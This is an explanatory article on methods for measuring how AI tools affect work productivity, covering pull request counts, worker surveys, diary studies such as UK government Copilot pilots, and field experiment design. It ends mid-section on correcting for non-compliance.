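Researchers can avoid guessing how long work takes by counting what people produce. In software, they usually count merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a team has accepted. They still have to estimate how many would have been merged without AI.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that engineers run from a text terminal. It estimates that early adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The engineers had already had other versions of Copilot for years, so this is the gain from adding a new kind of AI tool. The gain over working without AI could be larger.

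Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none, so a direct comparison with non-adopters would attribute to the tools output that was already higher. To avoid this, the researchers took active engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5, 2026, and randomly divided a sample of engineers who never used them into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier data to relate the adopters' daily output to that of the ten groups. They then used the model and the groups' output from January 5 to April 29 to predict what the adopters would have merged without the tools. The 24 percent is the difference between that prediction and what the adopters did merge.

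This removes stable differences between the two kinds of engineer and anything that affected both, such as holidays, but not a change that affected only adopters in January. For example, an engineer might try a coding agent because a big coding project is about to start. As a check, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025, and found a change of −1.1 percent, with an interval of −10.6 to 8.6. This is evidence that the method doesn't produce large false gains for this group, but it can't rule out the effect of another change that began in January.

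They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15 percent more in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in weeks without them, and 50 percent more when they used them on five or more days. The researchers don't treat this as a causal effect, because the work in heavy-use weeks may have been easier. Those weeks may also have been busier.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and tried to account for busy weeks by holding constant the time each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it. Heavy use barely predicted their teammates' output, which is evidence against a shared deadline as the explanation. Using Copilot in Word or Teams barely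 predicted pull requests either, so general enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the result. But holding coding time constant also excludes any benefit of finishing sooner from the estimate, and an unrecorded cause could still have raised both Copilot use and output in the same week.

### What the counts leave out

Counting merged pull requests gives the same weight to one that fixes a serious fault and one that renames a variable. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used the number of characters typed as a proxy for productivity, which is an even less direct measure of value. Surveys can at least include separate questions about speed and value, as METR's does.

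The size of the gain depends heavily on what researchers count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the earlier level and commits (saved sets of changes) to 2.8 times. The number of projects they worked on rose to 1.5 times the earlier level, and releases of finished software to only 1.3 times. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one release can contain more features than another.

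Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They also found that new apps became more common overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't separate these explanations.

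Counts become harder to trust once they are targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers weren't raising the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain that the researchers linked to AI. These checks are good evidence against gaming, though the researchers stress that they don't show what the added code was worth.

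Some of the burden fell on reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The rate at which developers reversed merged changes stayed flat, so there was no sign of an immediate fall in quality. But developers also use review to learn from one another and keep track of a codebase. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon to identify ease of review, technical expertise and ownership of the work as parts of productivity, none of which a count of merged code measures.

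Estimating value from a count of output requires a model of how that output contributes to the whole job. Kwa applies one to Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI sped up nothing else, total output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high under a standard economic model. This assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code would shrink to about 4.4-fold, and total output would be about 2.1 times as high.

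## Surveys and the questions they put to workers

Workers can judge things that a count of merged code leaves out, such as whether the extra code was worth writing. Surveys collect these judgments, but "How much faster does AI make you?" is hard to answer because a worker has to recall what they worked on, imagine doing the same work without AI, combine the comparisons into one number, and decide whether to share it with whoever is asking.

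### From a year's work to one number

The further back a question goes, the harder it is to answer from memory. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks employees what percentage of their work involved AI tools twelve months earlier, which few people will remember well. The company survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asks only about the past week, and respondents can report hours lost to a tool as well as hours saved. Unusually good and bad weeks largely cancel out across many respondents, but memory errors may not if people remember the chatbot's successes better than its failures.

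Workers have difficulty imagining their work without AI because some of it would not exist. An analyst who now adds charts to each report because a chatbot makes them easy has to decide whether to count the hours they would have taken by hand. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys do count such work, which would make the speed gain look larger. A long-time user may also have no recent report written without AI to use as a comparison.

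Averaging can overstate her speedup even if she remembers and imagines everything correctly. Suppose she wrote ten reports that would each have taken five hours by hand. With AI, five of them took one hour each and the other five still took five. If she averages the ten speedups, she gets a threefold gain ((5 × 5 + 5 × 1) ÷ 10 = 3). But the ten reports took 30 hours instead of 50, so overall she was only about 1.7 times as fast (50 ÷ 30).

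Percentage answers are also ambiguous. If a worker's answer of 40 percent means that tasks take 40 percent less time, she works about 1.67 times as fast. If it means that she gets 40 percent more done per hour, tasks take only about 29 percent less time.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. One value question asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The third asked for a fraction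 of the value, which was meant to be roughly the reciprocal of the answer in months, so someone who would have needed two months should answer one half.

The median speed gain was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected speed to be higher, because people take on low-value tasks that AI makes quick, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI speeds up nothing else. The speed gain for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website is worth little. But the medians don't show whether such tasks explain the gap, because respondents who averaged their speedups as the analyst did would also report high speed gains, even if AI hadn't changed which tasks they did.

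The wording of the value questions mattered too. Answers to the months and fraction questions differed noticeably, although they should have matched. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, because several people have to coordinate their work, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Some disagreement is reasonable because the questions measure slightly different things, but the estimates ranged widely, from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question.

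To find careless answers, METR gave each response points for anomalies. A respondent got three points for claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models in general, and at least one point if the parts of their working time added up to 150 percent or more. METR removed the 10 of 359 responses that scored more than five points. Only about a third of respondents had no anomalies, and impossible time allocations were the most common problem. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. But these checks can't catch a consistent mistake. Someone who wrongly believes AI doubles her output can answer the value questions with two months, two copies and one half, and pass every check.

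The survey used the same wording to ask about three dates. Respondents estimated their value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The first figure is close to what developers in METR's early 2025 trial believed about their own speed at the time, so respondents may remember their old impressions fairly well. But those impressions were unreliable, since developers in the trial overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

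The sample is also a problem. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own staff's networks, and paid about 70 percent of them an average of $200. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have thought more about AI than those who ignored the email. If respondents had an average gain of 2x and everyone else had 1.2x, the average for everyone emailed would be 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 1.2, or about 1.2x. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains, so the medians are probably too high for technical workers in general.

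METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR suggests that staff, who know about the earlier trial, may have corrected their estimates toward the truth or overcorrected. They may also do different kinds of work, or be less free to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly toward the explanation that staff corrected their estimates toward the truth. Telling a random half of respondents about the trial before they answer would show how much that knowledge lowers estimates, but not which half's estimates were more accurate.

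METR also examined the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two value questions. It could inspect public work from two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two had given too little detail to judge. METR now recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased, about employees' gains. Managers see what a team delivers, but they may know less about how long the work took.

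### What people are willing to admit

Some respondents know the answer but don't want to give it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, even in an anonymous survey. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tested for it with indirect questioning, which relies on people being more open about others' behavior than their own. They asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and then about their peers'. About 60 percent said they used AI themselves, while the figure for peers was about 90 percent.

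The University of Chicago's account of the study argues that the two figures should be about the same because the students are one another's peers. When the researchers asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, many mentioned shame or the fear of seeming lazy or incompetent. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, Imas estimates that the true figure is about 90 percent but acknowledges that the researchers had no record of what students actually did.

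Students may instead overestimate their peers' use, because an open ChatGPT window is easy to notice and a student working without one isn't. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink for similar reasons. It also describes the 90 percent as the share who believed the average student uses AI. If the question was worded that way, the gap could arise without any lying. On a campus where 60 percent of students use AI, the typical student is a user, and every well-informed respondent could say so truthfully.

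Asking about days per week avoids this problem. The most common answer about oneself was zero to one day, while the median answer about peers was four to five. These answers suggest a large gap, but subtracting one from the other doesn't give its size, because a most common answer and a median are different kinds of average.

A list experiment can detect concealment without asking anyone to guess about peers. Researchers show a random half of respondents a list of harmless activities and ask how many they have done, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with the sensitive activity added. If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second group's is 2.1, about 30 percent have done the sensitive activity, though nobody has had to admit it. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates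 and estimated a rate of cheating with AI almost three times the rate students admitted when asked directly. This is better evidence of concealment than the Chicago gap, but students have more reason to hide cheating than to hide ordinary AI use.

*Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the programming students in an anonymous survey admitted to cheating with AI-generated code, and treats this as a sign that students are willing to admit it. But the survey doesn't show how many others cheated without admitting it, and only one of 15 students offered an interview on the subject accepted.

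Workers who hide their AI use from a manager may still be honest about it with an outsider. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of AI skills at work, cites a survey in which 53 percent of employees said they don't tell their employers that they use AI.

Their caution has some basis. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which hired workers relied less on AI, and performed worse, when evaluators could see how much they used it. When workers from the first job later acted as evaluators, they penalized someone slightly more for following three additional AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

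At a firm that encourages AI, the bias could be in the opposite direction, since Imas expects employees who feel they should be using AI more to exaggerate their use. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), which draws on a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees, found that employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to report using AI several times a week or more. Makridis attributes this to managers encouraging adoption, but that encouragement could also make people more willing to say they use AI.

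### Why adoption figures disagree

Ling and colleagues report that surveys of AI adoption in the same setting can differ by as much as 40 percentage points. Respondents' honesty may explain part of the difference, but much also depends on how each survey defines use. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 US workers for Northeastern University. They counted as AI users those who used it for work at least once a month, and left out the 10 percent who had tried it only once or twice. The table compares their figures with those from the Gallup panel and with an earlier weekly estimate by Bick and colleagues, cited by Makridis.

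| Survey | When | What counts as use at work | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Late 2024 | At least once in the past week | 23% |
| Makridis | Early 2026 | Several times a week or more | Over 27% |
| Makridis | Early 2026 | Frequent or occasional use | About 48% |
| Lazer and colleagues | Summer 2026 | At least once a month | 45% |
| Lazer and colleagues | Summer 2026 | Ever tried | 55% |

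Part of the nearly twofold difference between the first row and the fourth comes from the reference period, so the difference doesn't show that adoption nearly doubled. A person who uses AI for work once every four weeks is a monthly user, but has only about a one in four chance of having used it in the week before a survey.

The definition of use also affects the measured trend. Because Gallup's panel follows the same people over time, Makridis could show that growth in AI use after 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones, not from new users. A yes-or-no question about AI use would have missed much of that growth.

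Surveys of firms and surveys of workers give different estimates of AI use. In 2024, about a third of US workers said their organization had started to integrate AI, but Makridis also cites an estimate of 18 percent by McElheran and colleagues. The lower figure comes from a 2018 Census Bureau survey of firms, well before ChatGPT, with each firm weighted by its number of employees. When every firm counts equally, the share falls below 6 percent, because large firms were much more likely to use AI. The person answering for a firm may also not know how much its employees use AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* cites a 2025 McKinsey analysis in which senior executives substantially underestimated their employees' use.

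A single national figure also leaves out large differences among workers. In the Gallup panel, nearly 46 percent of the highest earners used AI frequently, compared with about 19 percent of those earning under $48,000. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers about their occupations and the tasks they use AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow": people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Survey respondents can name their occupation, but Bick, Blandin and colleagues find that classifications of chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share.

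### Hours saved

Surveys that ask for hours saved avoid some of the ambiguity of percentages, but a few large answers can dominate the total. In the Northeastern survey, 33 percent of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9 percent who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of hours saved. If this group had reported twice its true savings, correcting the error would cut the national total by more than a quarter.

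Some workers may also have a reason to underreport the hours AI saves them, since their employer might fill those hours with more work. Among workers who said that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The headline result is that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week, but according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this is the average among those who reported a net saving. If, for illustration, 80 percent of scientists saved seven hours and the rest saved none, the average for all of them would be 5.6 hours.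 The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, and Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that this may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

Checking AI outputs uses up some of the time AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. It is unclear whether respondents subtracted this before reporting their hours saved. If they didn't, someone who reported saving seven hours and spent a quarter of that time checking would have a net saving of 5.25 hours.

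Scientists said they put most of the saved time back into research, but that doesn't mean they produced proportionally more findings. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. If a scientist generates hypotheses twice as fast but can't run more experiments, the value of the research may increase only slightly.

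### Reasons, worries and people who don't use AI

Codreanu and colleagues also analyzed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, but those logs couldn't show whether a scientist's backlog had grown. The logs also left out specialized models, such as those that predict protein structures, which scientists in the survey reported using about as much as coding assistants. Employers' logs can similarly miss AI tools that workers bring themselves. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of knowledge workers, in which around 78 percent of those who used AI at work reported bringing their own tools.

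Surveys can also ask how the work feels. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they had spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, but most reported no change in mental effort. A log that records less time spent on a draft can't show whether the work was less tiring.

Lazer and colleagues found that 27 percent of workers aged 18 to 24 expected AI to have only a negative impact on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15 percent of those aged 25 to 64. Such worry may help explain why some workers avoid AI or hide their use of it from a manager, though the answers don't show what will happen to those jobs.

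People who don't use AI are missing from conversation logs. Among workers who used AI less than once a month or never, 10 percent said it was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 51 percent of regular users. The first group may have jobs where AI helps less, or they may have seen less of what it can do.

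## Diary studies of AI use at work

Diaries avoid much of the memory problem in surveys, because people report on a day or even an hour at a time. But people still have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, so diaries are better evidence of what they did and how it felt than of how much time they saved.

### Kinds of diary

In an end-of-day diary, people answer the same few questions each evening. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* followed design students over 14 days of teaching. The students rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Today, I used generative AI to support my design learning tasks." Their answers show how much they used AI that day, but not how well. A student who compared and reworked several AI designs could give the same answer as one who copied the first.

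A task diary has an entry for each piece of work, though some cover only work done with AI. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants filled in a short form every time they used an AI model over four days, noting which model they chose, why, and how satisfied they were. Such a diary can cover all the AI products a person uses, which no single company's logs can do. But it has no entries for work done without AI to use as a comparison, and people may not bother to record a question to an AI that took ten seconds.

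In some diary studies, researchers send prompts to control when participants report. *When happiness strengthens engagement and performance*, a study of happiness at work, emailed employees three questionnaires a day for ten working days. Each closed after two hours, so employees couldn't fill in several days' questionnaires at once. Other studies send prompts at random moments, which lets researchers estimate how people divide their time. If an analyst is using a chatbot at 12 of 60 random prompts, she probably spends about a fifth of her working time on it, with a standard error of about five percentage points. The estimate will be too low if she ignores prompts while she is busy with the chatbot.

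Repeated entries also let researchers compare the same person's days with AI and days without it. Someone who rates everything highly will do so on both, so the habit cancels out in the comparison.

To report time saved, diary participants still have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, go without language models for four working days. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. People who make this mistake in a diary will report too small a saving. Developers in METR's early 2025 trial made the opposite mistake, so researchers can't assume the error always runs in the same direction. Ten people selected for their reliance on AI are also a narrow basis for a general correction. They wrote 200 diary entries, which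 equals the required minimum of five per person per day, so the total shows little about how often they missed AI.

### A week of Copilot at a UK department

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows how much a diary's follow-up questions can change the result. From October to December 2024, the department had 1,000 licenses for M365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. About 70 percent went to volunteers and about 30 percent to staff chosen at random.

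For one week in November, the department asked license holders to list in an Excel workbook each task they used Copilot for. For each task, they recorded the hours it took, the hours they would have expected it to take without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a license. The workbook didn't require people to log tasks as they did them, so some may have relied on memory at the end of the week. Some also entered minutes instead of hours or combined several tasks into one, and the evaluators removed the cases they could identify.

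The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32 percent, covering 1,424 tasks. Only 18 percent of the diaries came from randomly chosen staff, which implies a response rate of roughly 18 percent in this group and 35 percent among volunteers. The department didn't reweight the results because the two groups reported similar satisfaction. But it doesn't list a similar test for time savings, and similar answers from respondents don't show how the two thirds who didn't respond would have answered.

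The average savings, in hours per task, depend heavily on what counts:

| Task | All tasks as reported | Adjusted for unused outputs | Also adjusted for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
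| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The first column of figures is the guessed time without Copilot minus the time with it. If respondents didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department replaced the saving with the time taken, as a negative number. For example, if someone spends one hour on an analysis that she thinks would have taken three by hand, she has saved two hours. If she wouldn't have done it without Copilot, it counts as a loss of one hour instead. The adjustment therefore lowers the figure by three hours, the full time she guessed it would take by hand.

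That adjustment is correct if the extra analysis was worthless, but it goes too far if the analysis had some value, for the same reason Kwa gives for not valuing extra code at zero. Because of how the question was worded, people may also have counted tasks they would otherwise have done a week later. The adjustment for unused outputs can also go too far. If someone discards Copilot's draft, writes the document herself and records the total time, all of that time counts as lost, although she would have spent most of it without Copilot.

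Still, the unadjusted figures are clearly too high as estimates of time freed up. Multiplying each average by the number of tasks gives a rough total for the week, equivalent to almost an hour saved per respondent per working day before the adjustments and about 25 minutes after. Without the two follow-up questions, the diary's estimate would have been more than twice as high.

Telemetry could not show which respondents were accurate. Microsoft's dashboard showed an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per license holder per working day, or nearly six a week, while respondents listed just under five tasks each in the diary. One task can take several actions, so these figures may not be as compatible as they seem. The dashboard also had no data on individuals, so the department couldn't compare anyone's diary with their log or find out whether respondents used Copilot more than license holders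 who didn't fill in the diary.

### Eleven observed sessions

The evaluators then watched 11 staff members do fictional tasks in February and March 2025. Participants shared their screens and thought aloud as they worked. Three Copilot users and three non-users analyzed a spreadsheet and presented the results on a slide. Another three users and two non-users summarized two reports and wrote an email about them. A second researcher scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

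On the data analysis, Copilot users took an average of 25 minutes and 1 second, compared with 20 minutes and 33 seconds for non-users. Users scored 1.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and quality, while non-users scored 2.7. Users made their slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 for accuracy against a perfect 5. They also finished summarizing in under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41 for non-users, and produced better summaries.

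The sample was so small that the difference in time would have disappeared if one of the three Copilot users had finished the analysis about 13 minutes sooner. The groups may also have differed in their skill with Excel. In addition, people chose when to use Copilot during the diary week, while the evaluators chose the task in the sessions. Copilot could save time on the analyses people choose to use it for and still slow them down on an assigned one.

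The Department for Business and Trade treats the sessions as supplementary evidence, but it also concludes that they show similar trends to the diary, so bias had little effect on the time savings. Eleven sessions can't support that conclusion, especially when the result for data analysis was the opposite of the diary's. The sessions are, however, a reason to test data analysis properly before counting the 0.6 hours as a gain.

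The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licenses hadn't noticed any improvement. However, it collected little data on this.

### The 26-minute and 19-minute figures

Two other evaluations of Copilot in the UK government produced similar-looking daily figures without using a diary. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 organizations, including the Department for Business and Trade, from October to December 2024. Toward the end, 7,115 users chose a band for the average time Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service calculated an average of 26 minutes by taking the midpoint of each band and counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

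Setting the top band at 60 minutes understates the largest reported savings. But users had to average their experience of the trial from memory, and the calculation did not subtract time for unused outputs or extra tasks. The 26-minute figure is therefore comparable to the diary's figure before adjustments, which is almost an hour, so its closeness to the adjusted 25 minutes is weak confirmation.

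The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took part in the same experiment but also ran its own evaluation. DWP (2026) surveyed 1,716 license holders and a comparison group of 2,535 staff without licenses, and used regression to compare their answers about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. In principle, this comparison removes the need to guess what work would be like without Copilot. But the report describes the answers as time spent on the tasks in one place and time saved in another, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

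The resulting 19 minutes a day is an average across the eight tasks, not a total for the day. The estimates for individual tasks range from 9 minutes for summarizing meetings to 26 for searching for information, and they add up to 155 minutes. That total is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt the individual estimates. When DWP asked the license holders directly, only 30 percent said Copilot saved them more than an hour. The 19 minutes also can't be compared with the 26 as a second estimate of the same quantity.

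The figure also depends on adjusting for people's interest in AI. License holders differed from the comparison group by about 10 minutes before any adjustment, and by 11 or 12 after adjusting for characteristics such as grade, age and type of job. Adding interest in AI raised the estimate to 19. DWP reasons that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks when they don't have Copilot, so a simple comparison hides some of the benefit. That may be true, but licenses went to those who came forward first, often with a manager's or colleague's backing, and the survey asked about their initial interest only after months of use. If a good experience with Copilot made people remember being keener than they were, adjusting for interest could distort the estimate.

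### Microsoft's "Dear Diary" trial

Random assignment provides a comparison group, so researchers don't have to guess what work would have been like without AI. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week trial that combined random assignment with a daily diary and telemetry. The trial enrolled 228 software engineers at Microsoft in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned engineers with little or no experience of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, either to start using it or to avoid AI coding tools. Engineers who already used Copilot formed a third group and kept using it.

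Participants submitted 1,235 end-of-day diaries. The final analysis covered the 106 people who completed at least one diary and the closing survey, and who followed their group's instructions: 35 new users, 29 people without AI and 42 existing users. Among new users, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools didn't change significantly. New users also became more convinced that they had a unique set of technical skills, but so did the group without AI, by almost the same amount, so this change can't be attributed to the tools.

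For telemetry, Butler and colleagues compared the three weeks of the trial with the six weeks before it:

effect = (change among new users) − (change among people without AI)

This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without Copilot. None of the six measures, which included code changes, pull requests and time spent in development software, showed a significant effect.

That result doesn't show that Copilot had no effect. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. For code changes, the power was 0.06, barely above the 0.05 chance of a false alarm in a standard test. The estimate was a fall of about 90 code changes, but its p-value of 0.5 implies a 95 percent interval of very roughly −350 to +170, so the data are consistent with either a real increase or a real decrease. Reported power was 1.0 for pull requests and development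 time, but Butler and colleagues don't say what size of effect this refers to, and a trial that is almost certain to detect a doubling of output can still miss a 10 percent gain.

The diaries help explain why an effect might have been hard to find. Many new users had little chance to code because they were planning, on call or on vacation. Only 56 percent of diaries from people allowed to use AI reported any use that day. Some people used Copilot instead of web searches, which might save time without changing the number of pull requests. Butler and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people need about 11 weeks with a similar tool before they report productivity gains.

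Many participants didn't follow the instructions. A quarter of the group without Copilot tried AI tools anyway, and a quarter of the new-user group never used them. Excluding these people made the sample smaller and upset the balance that random assignment had created. Of those who remained, 10 of the 35 new users were women, compared with 3 of the 29 people without AI. Even a precise null result would apply only to Copilot as it was in 2023, so it could easily be consistent with the gains that Murphy-Hill and colleagues attributed to coding agents at Microsoft in 2026.

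The changes in opinion need the same caution. Engineers can enjoy a tool, and find it useful for tedious work, without getting more done.

### General opinions and individual tasks

A diary that covers all of a person's work can show where their general opinion about AI comes from. For *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) had 22 developers at the software company SAP log their tasks over three working days, including tasks done without AI. The developers logged 445 tasks, recording when each started and ended and rating how mentally demanding and how productive it was.

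The developers in Brandebusemeyer and colleagues' study rated tasks with AI as more productive overall. But they used AI mostly for development work such as coding and testing, which they rated as more productive than meetings or administration anyway. Among development tasks alone, the average productivity rating was 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without, a difference that was not significant. Mental demand was significantly higher with AI, at 4.72 against 4.14. Yet in a questionnaire before the study, the same developers had generally agreed that AI increased their productivity, averaging 4.32 out of 5.

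The questionnaire answers could still be right. The difference of about 0.2 points has a standard error of 0.2, so a gain of 0.6 points would be compatible with the diary. Developers may also turn to AI when a task is hard. The task's difficulty would then explain the extra mental demand, and keeping productivity steady would be a benefit. The diary can't separate these possibilities, because it has no rating of how the same task would have gone without AI.

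The amount of AI use was not entirely natural either. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), the first report on the study, states that the researchers encouraged participants to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day, so some may have used it on tasks where they normally wouldn't. Taking part can also change habits, and 16 of the 22 participants said they would use AI differently afterward. Randomly deciding, task by task, whether each developer could use AI would show whether the tool or the choice of task made the work more demanding.

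## Field experiments with and without AI

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign who works with AI, which provides a comparison that logs, surveys and diaries lack. The result still depends on what researchers randomize, whether participants follow the assignment and, increasingly, whether people will agree to work without AI.

### People, teams, tasks and occasions

If a consulting firm randomizes by person, each analyst has the chatbot for the whole trial or not at all. The comparison covers everything AI changes about their work, including which reports they choose to write and how they improve with practice. But output varies a lot from person to person, so the trial needs many analysts. The comparison also assumes that one analyst's access doesn't affect another's output. If analysts with the chatbot share its drafts with colleagues who don't have it, both groups benefit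 and the measured gain shrinks.

Randomizing by team keeps most of this sharing within one group. It can also show effects that appear only when colleagues all have the tool, such as shorter meetings. But the estimate is less precise, because members of a team tend to resemble one another. For teams of m people whose outputs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 people provide about as much information as 360 assigned individually.

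When a trial randomizes by task, each person does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences between people matter less and a small group can be enough. But researchers have to list the tasks before randomizing them, so the trial measures a speed gain on those tasks and leaves out work that people would take on only because they have AI. It also can't show slow changes in skill, because those would affect the tasks without AI too.

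Tasks can also affect one another. Recht (2025) argues in *Are developers finally out of a job?* that a trial METR ran in this way breaks the standard assumption that the assignment of one unit doesn't change the outcome of another. For example, an analyst who wears herself out on a report without AI may be slower on the next one with it.

A micro-randomized trial randomly assigns participants to conditions again on each occasion. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practiced over five weeks. After each practice, they were randomly assigned to receive AI feedback or not, and to reflect on either the whole session or single utterances. Students who got feedback and reflected on utterances rated the exercise 1.29 points more useful on a seven-point scale than those who got no feedback and reflected on the session. Feedback with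 reflection on the session made almost no difference (0.05 points). The design is suited to measuring immediate effects like these, though students rated only 91 of the 171 practices.

### Correcting for people who ignore the assignment

Some people who receive an AI tool never open it, and some in the control group find a way to use one. The difference between the groups as assigned is called the intention-to-treat effect, and it shows what offering the tool achieves. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers divide by the difference in use:

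effect of use = difference in outcome between groups ÷ difference in share using AI

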